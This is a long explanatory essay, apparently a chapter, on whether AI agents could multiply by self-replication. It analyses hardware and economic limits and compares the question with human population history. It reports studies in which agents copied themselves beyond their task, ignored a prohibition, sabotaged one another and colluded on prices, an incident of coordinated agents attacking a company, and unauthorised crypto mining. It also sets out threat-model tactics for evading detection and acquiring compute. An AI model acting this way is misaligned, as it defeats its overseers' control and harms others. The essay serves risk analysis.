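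The threshold is very sensitive to these invented numbers. If losses double, the group needs a success rate of 40 per cent, and the threshold rises from 463 agents to about 1.7 million. Crawley and Tanaka also assume that hardware never runs short and that a large population is no easier to detect than a small one. They call the model a toy theory and do not claim that any present population is near a threshold, but they argue that tests have been too small to show whether one is. OpenAI ran about 10,000 agents at once on a mathematical problem, but its published results for cybersecurity-related tasks cover groups of at most 16.

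### How soon the hardware would run out

In Palisade's demonstration across four countries, each copy took just under 54 minutes to make. If every copy, old and new, kept producing another at that rate, the population would double 26.8 times in a day, turning one copy into about 120 million.

There are not enough chips for that. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), by the research institute Epoch AI, estimates that by the end of 2025 manufacturers had sold chips with the combined processing capacity of about 20 million Nvidia H100s, of which the equivalent of roughly 12 to 16 million was in operation. At one chip per copy, as in the demonstration, the imaginary population would use up 16 million after about 21 hours.

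The comparison is rough because most of the servers had A100s, an older and weaker chip, and because an H100-equivalent is a measure of capacity rather than a physical chip. But even a large error in the stock would make little difference. With three times as many chips, the population would run out less than an hour and a half later. Failed attempts would not change much either. If only a third of attempts succeeded, as Qwen3.6-27B's did against its first target, the chips would last a little over two days.

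Copying is therefore already fast enough for runaway growth. An actual population would fall far short of these numbers because its members could not get access to most of the machines. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. The 86 sites in Epoch AI's *AI data centers* held an estimated 44 per cent of AI compute in September 2026. An agent that got into one of these sites might reach many chips at once, but the owners' paying customers would notice if the chips were busy with something else.

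Epoch AI's count of dedicated AI chips leaves out gaming graphics cards, which would add to the supply. Air and colleagues point out that the smaller models they tested are small enough to run on the newest consumer cards. An agent could use these cards without entering a data centre, although they are spread across millions of homes and their owners often switch them off.

#### Memory and power

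Each copy also needs enough chip memory to hold the model. At two bytes each, the 27 billion parameters of Qwen3.6-27B take up 54 of the 80 gigabytes on each A100 that Palisade used. The larger Qwen3.5-122B-A10B needed two H100s. A one-terabyte model would need at least 13 chips with 80 gigabytes each, so 16 million such chips could hold about 1.2 million copies. Storing each parameter less precisely saves memory but can make the model worse. The same hardware can therefore hold far more copies of a weak model than of a strong one.

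Chips also need electricity. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reports that this many chips require over 10 gigawatts, roughly twice the consumption of New York City. At the same ratio, 120 million would require about 80 gigawatts. An agent that takes over existing machines uses electricity that somebody else already pays for, but a population expanding beyond those machines would need new power supplies. These would have to power whole data centres, which typically draw about twice as much as the chips inside them, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*.

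#### The output of new chips

The stock of AI compute tripled in 2025, doubling about every seven and a half months. Once a population of AI copies had filled all the machines it could get, it could grow only as fast as new ones became available, so a population that had been doubling every four days would have to wait months for the next doubling. Epoch AI reports that growth in the capacity added each quarter has slowed, from roughly sixfold in 2023 to about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Spending on AI chips and data centres is already approaching a trillion dollars a year, almost 1 per cent of world output, so it cannot keep doubling for many years unless the whole economy grows much faster.

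Better software can run more agents on the same chips. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reported in November 2026 that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw compute grew 2.6-fold. At 4.6-fold a year, the maximum number of agents doubles about every five and a half months, which is still much slower than agents could copy themselves.

### What a copy would have to earn

An agent that rents its hardware pays by the hour. Air and colleagues put the rent of one A100, enough for Qwen3.6-27B, at 1 to 2 dollars an hour. A copy that runs all the time would therefore cost 8,760 to 17,520 dollars a year. The two H100s for the larger Qwen model cost 5 to 8 dollars an hour, or about 44,000 to 70,000 dollars a year.

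To stay switched on, a copy must earn at least p + c an hour, where p is the rent and c covers other running costs, such as fees and data traffic. It must earn more than this for the population to survive, because the survivors also have to replace the copies that people shut down. If starting a new copy costs s dollars and a fraction d of the copies stops running each day, replacement costs ds dollars per copy per day. The population breaks even when the average copy earns

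e = p + c + ds/24

dollars an hour. If copies earn more than this and spend the surplus on further copies, their number rises.

Suppose rent is 1.50 dollars an hour, other running costs are negligible, and starting a new copy costs 144 dollars, or four days' rent, which covers failed attempts and the time before the copy finds work. If one copy in ten is shut down each day, replacement adds 60 cents an hour, so the break-even point is 2.10 dollars an hour. A copy that earns 3 dollars an hour has 36 dollars a day left after rent and can pay for a new copy every four days, which gives the R of 2.5 in the first row of the table. If earnings fall by a quarter, to 2.25 dollars, the copying rate halves and R drops to 1.25. A small change in income can therefore decide whether a population grows quickly, slowly or not at all.

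A fugitive agent would struggle to keep its earnings high, because anybody can download the same open-weight model, rent the same chip and offer the same work. Customers have no reason to pay it more, and competition pushes the price towards the cost of running the model. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) nevertheless treats reinvestment as a possible route to growth. It defines an AI instance as a fixed amount of compute, enough to run one copy of a reference model, and assumes that instances bring in revenue and attention that can pay for more instances. The arithmetic is the same whether the agent or its owner decides to reinvest, so it also applies to authorised copying.

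An agent that steals its compute does not need customers to pay for it. Crawley and Tanaka mention stolen access keys, which charge an agent's use of a model to somebody else's account, and computers that the agents have broken into. Criminals already secretly mine cryptocurrency on other people's computers. But an agent that relies on stolen compute has to keep finding new machines as their owners discover the copies.

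### How quickly defenders would have to find the copies

If the chance of discovery is the same every day, the ten-day median for detecting an intrusion implies that defenders find about 7 per cent of the copies a day and that a copy runs for about two weeks on average. A population of copies on hijacked machines then grows only if each copy takes over, on average, more than one suitable machine in those two weeks. Copying takes only an hour or so, so growth depends much more on how quickly copies find targets than on how quickly they copy themselves. If large file transfers or busy processors led defenders to discover half of the copies within a day, each copy would have only about a day and a half on average to find its next machine.

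Copies also become more likely to be discovered as their population grows, because more victims complain and more investigators look for the cause. Suppose that in the earlier population, where b is 0.25 and d starts at 0.1, every additional thousand copies raises the daily shutdown rate by 0.01. Growth then stops at 15,000 copies, when shutdowns match new copies. Growth is again logistic, but defenders determine the carrying capacity instead of hardware. The 0.01 figure is invented, but a population could clearly level off this way while almost all of the world's chips were still being used for other things.

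Constant rates leave out sudden losses. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* notes that a flaw in shared weights, a cut in the energy supply or a coordinated shutdown can hit all the instances of one lineage at once. A repair that blocks one copy's way of getting in may also block thousands of others. But *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that once a population has spread across many organisations, nobody has the authority to enforce a shutdown on all of them. The Code Red worm returned because a few computers had wrong clocks, which shows that a population can survive a general shutdown even if only a few copies keep running.

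### METR's threat model and the reply from competition

METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities, published *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* in November 2024. According to a summary by Air and colleagues, it treats autonomous agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown as a distinct class of threat. The danger comes from a loop in which agents earn or steal money, buy compute with it, and use some of that compute to get more money. As long as the agents take in more than they spend, they need no help from the company that trained the model.

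Agents could acquire compute and avoid detection with methods that competent human criminals already use. They could rent chips from companies that ask few questions, pay people to buy graphics cards in shops, or recruit somebody to set up a front company. They could also split into dozens or hundreds of groups with separate accounts and machines, so that the discovery of one group would not reveal the others. The most cautious version of the argument is only that such agents would be hard to eliminate completely, even if governments could keep them away from most of the world's chips.

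METR has since concentrated on a wider set of risks. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) announces a first comprehensive assessment of the near-term risk that AI companies lose control of their most advanced systems. A later METR report, discussed in 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report*, examines whether AI systems could already start unauthorised deployments inside AI companies. An agent might want more compute there simply to complete its task, since developers reward models for solving problems by whatever means they find, and METR saw agents routinely try to cheat on its hardest tasks. A copy hidden in an AI company's own data centre pays no rent and needs no customers, so the break-even formula does not limit its growth, which depends instead on whether the company tracks what its chips are doing.

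A common reply to METR's argument is that agents outside the companies would lose the competition for chips. OpenAI expects to spend 50 billion dollars on compute in 2026. Anthropic has agreed to pay up to 15 billion dollars a year for a data centre with about 300,000 H100-equivalents and part of a second one. Epoch AI thinks these two companies are the most likely cause of this year's rise of about 30 per cent in the hourly price of AI chips. In the earlier example, the same rise would increase the rent from 1.50 to 1.95 dollars and cut the surplus of a copy earning 3 dollars by nearly a third.

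The companies also have better models. An agent that carries its own weights would probably be using an open-weight model, and Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts these 6 to 7 months behind closed models in cyber capabilities. The owner of a better model can earn more per hour from the same chip, and so can pay more to rent it. Without some special skill or knowledge, the agent would be selling a worse service than many well-financed competitors.

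The reply is convincing about how much of the world's compute such agents could get. If a population somehow made a billion dollars a year and spent all of it on A100s, it would be spending a fiftieth of OpenAI's compute budget. That would keep between 57,000 and 114,000 copies running, which is less than 1 per cent of the number of H100-equivalents in operation at the end of 2025. But 57,000 copies working day and night could do a lot of damage, and competition would not make them disappear, because legitimate companies do not compete for the proceeds of fraud or for the processors in old TV boxes. Prices and better-funded rivals can keep a population of unauthorised agents small, but somebody would still have to shut it down.

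### Why exponential growth must end

All of these limits can rise as factories make more chips, utilities build more power stations, and engineers find ways to run a model on less hardware. The copies, or the people who own them, could pay for some of this expansion, which in the distant future could extend beyond the Earth.

The resources available to a population spreading through space grow at best with the cube of time, as a reader noted in a comment under Hanson's blog post *Ems Like Alters?*. If the population spreads in every direction at speed v, after t years it has reached everything in a sphere of volume (4/3)πv³t³. If matter and energy are about equally common everywhere, doubling the time gives eight times the resources. But the percentage growth per year is 3/t, so it keeps falling, to about 3 per cent after a century and 0.3 per cent after a thousand years.

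A population that keeps growing by the same percentage must eventually outgrow its resources, however small the percentage. If copies spread through space at a constant speed, the volume they can reach grows only as the cube of time. After 300 years, even a population growing by 1 per cent a year would be growing faster than that volume. Faster spacecraft would make the volume larger, but it would still grow as the cube of time, and no spacecraft can exceed the speed of light. Greater efficiency helps only for a time, unless the matter and energy that a copy needs can shrink for ever. If engineers could run a thousand copies on the resources that one needs now, a population that doubled every four days would use up the improvement in 40 days.

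## Whether AI agents would multiply and compete if allowed to

Every growth calculation for AI copies assumes that the copies keep copying themselves. In most experiments, AI systems copied themselves because researchers told them to. Two arguments suggest that some systems would also do so without being told. The instrumental argument is that extra copies help with almost any goal, so a capable agent has a reason to make them. The selection argument is that the systems that copy themselves most will become the most common, even if nearly all the others have no tendency to copy themselves.

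### Copies as a means to an end

In *The basic AI drives*, Omohundro (2008) argued that advanced AI systems would tend to protect themselves from harm and acquire resources, even if their goals were harmless. An agent can't pursue its goal once it is switched off, and money and hardware help with most goals. AI safety researchers call this instrumental convergence, because systems with very different goals would converge on the same means. Copying serves both purposes, since a second copy can continue if the first is lost and can also share the work.

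AI systems could multiply without a reproductive drive, though the lack of one is a common objection to the idea that they would. Animals evolved such a drive, but a restaurant chain opens new branches because another branch makes more money. Omohundro uses the word "drives" only for tendencies that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted".

The instrumental argument doesn't imply that every agent would want as many copies as possible. Suppose an agent has a single task and a 90 per cent chance of completing it, and its copies fail independently of one another. A second copy raises the chance that at least one succeeds to 99 per cent, a third to 99.9 and a fourth to 99.99. If another copy is worth running only when it adds at least half a percentage point, the agent should stop at three. Identical copies also tend to fail for the same reasons, so the extra ones add even less. But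 an agent whose goal is to make as much money as possible has reason to keep adding copies as long as each new one earns more than it costs.

The philosopher Maarten Boudry answers the title question of *What Does AI Want?* with "nothing much". In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* he calls the argument from instrumental convergence "weak and speculative". A version of that essay, Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), explains that the argument depends on contested assumptions about how a system's intelligence relates to its motives. A model trained to do what users ask might treat an unrequested copy as a mistake, even if the copy would be useful. Omohundro's wording is consistent with this, because training could counteract the drive, though experiments are needed to show how reliably it does so.

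### How a rare type becomes the majority

*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) argues that natural selection operates on any systems that compete and vary, including AI systems. This argument does not depend on what most agents want. Biologists usually give three conditions for natural selection: individuals differ, their offspring inherit the differences, and the differences affect how fast individuals multiply.

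Suppose that 1 per cent of a population of AI agents doubles in number every month and the rest doubles every two months. After t months, the ratio of fast copiers to slow ones is (1/99) × 2^(t/2). The fast copiers become the majority when this ratio passes 1, at t = 2 × log₂ 99, or about 13.3 months.

| Month | Fast copiers | Slow copiers | Share of fast copiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 9,900 | 1% |
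| 6 | 6,400 | 79,200 | 7% |
| 12 | 409,600 | 633,600 | 39% |
| 18 | 26 million | 5 million | 84% |
| 24 | 1.7 billion | 41 million | 98% |

No copy in the table changes its behaviour or goals. The population changes only because one type multiplies faster, as can happen when some human groups have unusually large families.

The population would run out of chips well before month 24, which would slow selection but not necessarily stop it. If the hardware were full and no copy ever shut down, the shares of fast and slow copiers would stay the same. But if a tenth of the copies shut down each month and a fast copier were twice as likely as a slow one to fill a vacant place, fast copiers would grow from 1 per cent of the population to half in about four and a half years.

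Hendrycks also concludes that the most successful agents will probably have undesirable traits, but this does not follow from the arithmetic alone. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) defines selfish traits as those that expand AIs' influence at the expense of humans. By this definition, an AI behaves selfishly if it helps people build more intelligent systems that are harder to understand, even if it means well. Whether such traits spread depends on what gets a system copied. If customers pay for honest and obedient assistants and can recognise them, selection will favour those traits.

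### Who decides which copies are made

Boudry and Friederich (2025) make this objection in *The Selfish Machine* by comparing AI systems to domestic animals. Farmers decide which cattle breed and have bred them to be docile. AI developers likewise decide which models to train further and which to withdraw. Some systems still leave more descendants than others, but developers can look ahead and select for docility. The more such planning directs the process, the less it resembles evolution in the wild. However, Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that superintelligent AI systems could be a grave danger if they "went feral" and reproduced without human supervision.

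In the two-type example, operators could cancel the fast copiers' advantage by removing about 29 per cent of them each month. A type that doubles each month and then loses 29 per cent grows by a factor of 1.41 a month, the same as a type that doubles every two months. Removing more would make the fast copiers' share fall. But operators can remove only the copies they recognise. If some fast copiers look like ordinary ones, they will survive the removals and make up a growing share of the fast type. Boudry himself points out that pests and bacteria evolve this way, and that centuries of effort have eradicated only one infectious disease, smallpox.

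In *Evolvable AI* (2026), Müller, Steels and Szathmáry propose controls on replication to keep AI evolution under control. They distinguish a breeder scenario, in which humans control reproduction, from an ecosystem scenario, in which selection arises in open environments without human control. In his commentary on the paper, Boudry agrees that uncontrolled evolution would be a serious threat but thinks the paper overstates how close it is. Their *Reply to Boudry* (2026) argues that even breeding can go wrong. Breeders judge a complex AI system by its behaviour in tests, which can easily miss a rare but catastrophic failure. Systems that deceive people could also gain influence over their breeders and eventually escape their control.

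Many arrangements fall between the two scenarios. A company might set a monthly budget and let its agents decide how many sub-agents to start and which instructions to give them. Humans then control total spending, while the agents decide which variants get copied. *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* (Rana and Singh, 2026) argues that the distinction will be hard to use in regulation until somebody turns it into measurable thresholds.

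Selection can act on AI agents even though computers copy files exactly. Copies of a single model with fixed instructions would give selection no differences to act on, but models from different companies already differ, as do agents with different instructions. The table above, for example, includes no mutations. Exact copying even helps a successful type, because its descendants keep whatever made it successful. Agents that rewrite their own notes and instructions can create new variation, and a system that can design its successor might change much more in one generation than an animal species does.

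### Selection in a simulated market

*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye et al., 2026) tested whether differences in instructions are enough. The 20 agents in each population all ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their system prompt, a short text of standing instructions. In each of 25 rounds, every agent had to answer a question such as (60494 × 65125) − (15306 × 43936). Each agent started with 1,000 units of currency and received 100 for any answer.

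One market fined agents 500 units for a wrong answer, while the other charged 1 unit per token of output and didn't penalize mistakes. When an agent went bankrupt, the experimenters' program replaced it with a new one, whose prompt was rewritten from that of one of the five most profitable survivors. Nobody told the agents how the market paid them or whether their answers were right, and they had no memory of earlier rounds.

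In the market with fines, an agent had to be right 80 per cent of the time to break even. Average accuracy there rose from 37 to 94 per cent. In the market that charged for tokens, average use fell from 309 to 160 tokens and accuracy fell from 37 to 10 per cent. The surviving prompts included "Silence is mandatory", and agents that do not write out their working are bad at long multiplication. Longer answers tend to be more accurate in this model, so selection for short answers also produced wrong ones, even though nobody had rewarded wrong answers.

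As a control, Pilgrim and colleagues ran populations in which they replaced two randomly chosen agents each round, and accuracy rose from 38 to 67 per cent. This could be chance, since there were only ten runs, but rewriting the prompts may in itself have tended to make them more careful. Some of the improvement in the market with fines might therefore have happened without selection. The collapse in the token market went in the opposite direction, so it is better evidence of selection.

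Selection also reduced the number of family lines. By the end, the leading founder's descendants averaged 93 per cent of the population in the token market, 47 per cent in the market with fines and 32 per cent in the control. In eight of the ten token runs, all twenty agents descended from a single founder.

Both sides of the domestication dispute can cite this result. The market that rewarded accuracy produced accurate agents, as Boudry would expect. His opponents can point to the market that rewarded only one trait, which also changed another that nobody was monitoring. The experiment is not evidence that agents would copy themselves, because the experimenters' program did all the copying.

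### Copying without an instruction

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Dive into the Agent Matrix*, tested whether AI agents would copy themselves without being asked in a realistic server environment. They ran 21 models as agents on a Kubernetes cluster, a group of machines on which a single command can start or stop copies of a program. Each agent was one of the programs on the cluster, and its task never mentioned copying. In one task, demand rose and the agent had to bring its queue of requests and its response time back to normal. In the other, an automatic process kept shutting down copies of the agent's service, and the agent had to keep the service available. Each model attempted each task ten times.

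Some copying was sensible, since more copies can handle more requests. Zhang and colleagues therefore measured the overuse rate, the share of trials in which an agent made more copies than the task required. The table gives this rate for nine of the models.

| Model | Overuse when demand rose | Overuse under threat of termination |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 100% | 0% |
| QwQ-32B | 100% | 0% |
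| Qwen3-32B, without reasoning | 100% | 40% |
| o4-mini | 60% | 30% |
| GPT-4o | 10% | 60% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 10% | 80% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without reasoning | 0% | 70% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 90% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0% | 0% |

When demand rose, Claude Sonnet 4 made 20 copies in ten trials, exactly two each time, while Qwen-2.5-72B made 66. Under threat of termination, Claude Sonnet 4 made too many copies in nine trials out of ten and Qwen-2.5-72B in none. A model's tendency to make too many copies therefore varies with the situation, and a test in one situation is a poor guide to behaviour in another. Zhang and colleagues conclude that more than half of the agents tended strongly towards uncontrolled self-replication under operational pressure.

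That conclusion is stronger than the results justify. An administrator unsure of future demand will also start a few too many servers. In the termination task, the agent was assigned to keep the service running, so it was at least partly following instructions when it replaced the lost copies. The closed models ran on the companies' own servers, so an extra "copy" of Claude was another instance of the agent software and did not include a second set of weights. The tests do show that an agent can take much more hardware than anyone asked for without any wish to survive.

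In a variation of the first task, the researchers forbade the agents to use or interfere with the cluster's resources. o4-mini then made copies in two trials, down from nine. When the researchers added that failure would lead to a shutdown, it made copies in three. Zhang and colleagues regard this as a sign that a threat to an agent's survival can override its restrictions, but the difference is only one trial. They also write that the Claude models obeyed the restriction and stopped copying. According to their table, Claude 3.7 Sonnet did stop, but Claude Sonnet 4 still copied itself in all ten trials.

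They also report that models copy less recklessly when they reason before acting. When demand rose, reasoning cut Qwen3-32B's overuse from ten trials to eight and Qwen3-8B's from seven to five. For the termination task, they base the claim on a risk score, which is the rate of successful copying multiplied by the average of the overuse rate and a scaled count of copies. Without reasoning, Qwen3-32B overused in 40 per cent of trials, so its score could not be above 0.70, but the table gives 0.85. With reasoning, it overused more often, in 70 per cent of trials.

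There is little other evidence of unprompted copying. The AI Security Institute has reported no spontaneous attempts at self-replication in its tests. Müller and colleagues write that AI systems have already replicated without explicit prompting, citing the Fudan group's study of March 2025, but Zhang and colleagues classify that study as a test of capability. Müller and colleagues also mention Palisade's experiments, but in those the researchers had told the agent to copy itself.

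A test could easily miss a rare tendency to self-copy. If one system in a thousand had it, a test of 300 randomly chosen systems would have about a three-in-four chance of including none. One such system matters only if its copies inherit the tendency. If every system had the same small chance of copying itself by accident, each copy would have that small chance too, and the line of copies would almost always end quickly. When a particular situation triggers the copying, as seems to have happened in the Kubernetes tests, whether it continues depends on whether the copy starts in the same situation, which it usually would if it included the whole conversation.

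Agents have sometimes taken resources without permission for purposes other than copying themselves. One agent linked to the Chinese company Alibaba reportedly mined cryptocurrency without authorisation. Mining could pay for the hardware that copies need.

### Whether copies would compete or cooperate

The argument for runaway growth also assumes that copies compete with one another until their incomes fall to subsistence. In 2010 Carl Shulman, writing about brain emulations, argued that copies with shared goals might cooperate instead. If two copies both want a disease cured, neither loses anything when the other gets the better computer, and one might agree to shut down if that freed hardware for the work. But copies that each want to keep themselves running would compete for hardware from the start, even with identical weights.

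Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) shows that identical weights do not guarantee shared goals. Researchers gave three agents running the same Claude model access to a shared piece of software and told each to rewrite it in a different programming language, without mentioning the other agents. Over four hours, the agents discovered one another, assumed the interference with their work was deliberate, and began to sabotage each other. Some of the programs they used for sabotage copied themselves, but Anthropic reports no case of a model copying itself.

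Anthropic ran 120 such episodes per model. Most episodes with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 either ended with one agent locking the others out or ran out of time. With the newer Mythos 5, 98 per cent ended in a truce, in some cases after one agent had won by force. In these truces, the agents usually recognised that they had conflicting orders, cleaned up the damage and asked a human to decide. In several episodes, Mythos 5 agents held a contest between the three versions, and the losers gave up their assignments. Anthropic does not think that greater capability automatically makes agents more cooperative, because its most capable models were also quick to use force.

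The agents also cooperated when their instructions made them rivals. Anthropic put three to eight agents in a market and told each to maximise its own profit. With a private channel, they explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without one, they still matched each other's prices to the penny by watching a public list. Copies that collude like this could keep their incomes above subsistence at their customers' expense. But in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do worse if both betray than if neither does, the agents all betrayed one another at the same time. And when agents with no way to communicate had to share a limited job queue, they flooded it with requests, making 2.4 million in one run in which only 117 jobs were accepted.

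Similar agents often make the same choice, which can look like cooperation or a stampede. In another experiment, 18 of 30 agents independently gave their part of a project exactly the same name. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* warns that, for the same reason, if one copy behaves badly, others might too. One of its cases is the July 2026 attack on the AI company Hugging Face by agents that OpenAI was testing. METR found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Hundreds of agents can evidently coordinate without permission, although about 500 of the 1,200 did not join the attack.

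Cooperation does not necessarily make a group more productive. Anthropic had 45 agents search 15 open-source projects for security flaws, sharing a forum and reviewing each other's findings. They found 266 flaws, while agents working separately found 21. But the group used about four times as many tokens, and roughly half of its findings came from parts of the code where the separate agents had not been told to look. In the parts that both the group and the separate agents searched, the two did about equally well for the number of tokens used. The result only weakly supports the idea, in Crawley and Tanaka's model, that a larger group succeeds more often because its members share discoveries.

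Even if the copies of one system cooperated perfectly, selection between different systems would continue. Worker ants cooperate closely within a colony, but colonies still fight over territory. A system whose copies help each other find hardware will probably spread faster than one whose copies do not. Cooperating copies could also agree to stop multiplying so that each kept a comfortable income, but this would work only if they could keep other systems off their hardware and out of their market. Otherwise, systems that kept copying themselves would take the hardware and business they left free.

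## Human population growth as a comparison

Human history includes both outcomes that people predict for AI copies. Until about 1800, populations tended to grow whenever the food supply did, and most people stayed poor. Since then, output has grown much faster than population, and birth rates have fallen almost everywhere, even though most parents could afford more children than their ancestors could. Whether free copying would lead to poverty depends partly on which period it resembles.

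### Malthus's argument

In 1798 Thomas Malthus, an English clergyman, published *An Essay on the Principle of Population*. He assumed that people need food and that they would go on wanting sex about as much as they did then. If nothing checks it, population therefore grows geometrically, multiplying by the same factor in every period. In the United States, where land was plentiful and people married young, it had doubled in about 25 years. Malthus thought that food production could at best grow arithmetically, by the same amount in every period, because farmers would have to turn to worse and worse land.

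If population and food both start at 1, and every 25 years population doubles while food increases by 1, population reaches 16 after a century and food reaches 5. After 225 years the figures are 512 and 10. People cannot live without food, so something must keep the population down long before then. Malthus distinguished positive checks, such as hunger, disease and war, which raise the death rate, from preventive checks, which lower the birth rate, mainly because couples put off marrying until they can support a family. In 1798 he thought nearly all these checks involved misery or vice. In the second edition, published in 1803, he also allowed for "moral restraint", meaning late marriage and abstinence before it.

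Malthus's argument requires only that people have more children when they are better off, and that the population can grow faster than the resources it lives on. It does not depend on his figures for food production. He had little evidence for them, and farmers have since far exceeded them.

### The Malthusian trap in history

In the simple Malthusian model, births rise and deaths fall as income per person rises, so the two are equal at some level of income, called subsistence income. If a better plough raises income above that level, the population grows and each family has less land, until income falls back to subsistence. The population is then larger but no richer than before, which is known as the Malthusian trap. People at subsistence income need not be close to starving. If they marry late, or if disease kills many of them, births and deaths balance at a higher income. Similarly, when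 more AI copies that pay for their own hardware are shut down, the income the copies need to break even rises.

The model fits most of history fairly well. The human population grew from perhaps 5 million when farming began to about a billion in 1800, an average of roughly 0.04 per cent a year. Thousands of years of inventions had made the population about 200 times as large, but most people still lived on little more than they needed.

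The plague that reached England in 1348 provides a more direct test. Together with later outbreaks, it roughly halved the population, which left the survivors with more land each. Labourers' real wages had about doubled by the mid-fifteenth century, then lost most of that gain over the next 150 years as the population recovered. In a 2011 paper, the economists Quamrul Ashraf and Oded Galor found that countries with better land and an earlier start in farming had denser populations in 1500, but not noticeably higher incomes per head.

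The Malthusian trap worked slowly, however. English wages stayed high for several generations after the plague, and Holland was unusually rich for a long time before 1800, though estimates of medieval incomes are rough. The delay came largely from the time it takes to raise children, so AI copies that take an hour to make would use up a gain in income much sooner.

### How people escaped

The first part of the escape was that economic output grew faster than the population. World population rose from 1.6 billion to over 6 billion in the twentieth century, as The Free Press notes, and growth peaked in the 1960s at a little over 2 per cent a year, enough to double the population in about 33 years. But the world economy was growing by about 5 per cent a year at the time, so average incomes rose even as the population grew faster than ever before.

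Human population growth is limited because a woman can bear only so many children, who need at least fifteen years or so before they can have their own. Few populations have ever grown by more than 4 per cent a year without immigration. An economy that grows faster than that will make people richer even if nobody has fewer children. Copies of an AI system have no comparable limit. An economy that doubled every year would be growing many times faster than any in history, but it would fall far behind a population of copies that doubled every four days.

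The second part was the demographic transition, the fall in death rates and then in birth rates that has accompanied rising prosperity. The UN Population Division's *World Population Prospects 2024* (2024) explains that the population grows quickly at first because death rates fall, especially among children, while families are still large. Growth then slows as birth rates fall, until the population levels off or shrinks. According to the IMF's *The Debate over Falling Fertility* (2025), women had an average of five children in 1950. The UN figure for 2024 is 2.25, and more than half of all countries are now below 2.1, the level at which each generation roughly replaces the one before.

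About 8.3 billion people are alive now, according to dpa-AFX's *Die Weltbevölkerung wächst* (July 2026). DataReportal's *Digital 2026* puts recent growth at 0.8 per cent a year, well under half the rate of the 1960s. In its latest projection, the UN Population Division expects the population to peak at about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s. It puts the chance of a peak before 2100 at 80 per cent, up from about 30 per cent a decade earlier.

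The peak may come sooner. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick (2026), in *Terra Incognita*, think humanity is probably already below replacement. According to Qazinform's *Global fertility may have fallen below replacement level for the first time*, they adjusted the UN's figures for recent birth registrations and got a rate of at most 2.19 children per woman. They put the global replacement level at 2.20, because in some countries more girls die young or fewer are born. They acknowledge that the difference is well within the margin of error. If present trends continue, they expect the population to peak at about nine billion around 2056.

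### Whether the causes of low fertility apply to copies

Most of the world's parents who had fewer children did so without being ordered to. A population of AI systems might also level off by itself if copying had a similar built-in limit. PRB's *Facts vs. Fiction* lists the main causes of the decline in fertility as lower child mortality, family planning, more education and jobs for women, and the move to cities. For the recent fall to very low levels, it adds rising costs, unstable work, later partnerships and changes in social norms.

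Children have become expensive mainly because they take so much of their parents' time, which is worth more as wages rise. Children on farms could start work young, but today parents support a child for two decades and receive little of what the child later earns. A copy of an AI system takes hardly any of its owner's time, and the owner can keep everything it earns from the first hour. Prosperity therefore raises the cost of a child but may lower the cost of a copy, if some of the new wealth goes into making chips cheaper. A shortage of chips would also make copies expensive, but that is a resource limit of the kind Malthus had in mind.

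Long schooling delays parenthood and makes each child more expensive to raise. The nearest equivalent for an AI system is training, which is slow and very expensive. But developers pay to train a model only once, however many copies they make, while every new engineer needs years of school. If a model costs a billion dollars to train and its owner runs a million copies, training comes to a thousand dollars a copy, and more copies would lower that figure. Training costs might limit the number of different models, but they give owners a reason to make more copies of each one.

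Contraception lets people have sex without having children. Evolution gave humans a strong desire for sex, which for most of history was enough to ensure that they had children. AI systems have no comparable desire that could be separated from copying. Software can block copying, for example by refusing an agent permission to start new servers. Couples choose contraception for themselves, but a block on copying is usually imposed by someone else, so it is more like a state limit on births.

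Lower child mortality may have an equivalent among AI agents. Parents who expect all their children to survive don't need extra births as insurance. An agent that makes copies as backups would likewise need fewer if nobody kept deleting them. In the Kubernetes tests described earlier, some models made too many copies only when an automatic process kept shutting them down, but others did so only when demand rose, so at most some models fit this pattern.

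The remaining reason for slower human population growth is that people want fewer children. Many want one or two and then want other things more, such as a career, free time or a better education for the children they have. A company that makes a profit on the thousandth copy of an AI system has no similar reason to stop there. Developers could train a system to seek few or no copies of itself, but its owner could still decide to make more.

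Economists also disagree about why people's wishes changed. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick find that birth rates have recently dropped most outside the rich countries, and most of all among women with little money or schooling. Qazinform reports 2025 fertility rates of 0.87 in Thailand and 1.01 in Colombia. The two economists conjecture that modern life makes it harder to have a third child and easier to have none, because it revolves around large organisations and formal qualifications. If they are right, wealth alone didn't cause the decline, and there is little reason to expect that a population of AI copies would choose to stop growing because it was well paid.

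The table compares a new child with a new copy of an AI system. The child's costs are American figures, and the copy's are the rental prices given earlier for a fairly small model.

| | Human child | AI copy |
|---|---|---|
| Time to maturity | two to three decades | seconds to about an hour, once hardware is available |
| Cost of one more | over $200,000 in the first 18 years, plus the parents' time | little to create, then about $9,000 to $18,000 a year to run |
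| Skills | learns almost everything afresh | starts with the original's training and, if copied, its notes |
| Death | certain, on average at about 73 | only if somebody deletes it and every saved file |
| Who decides | usually the parents | the owner, the operator or the agent itself |

### From people to ideas and back

More people also have more ideas, and better ideas let the same land or machinery support more people. In *The Duplicator*, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, describes the resulting loop, in which people think of improvements, output rises, families can afford more children, and the larger population thinks of improvements faster.

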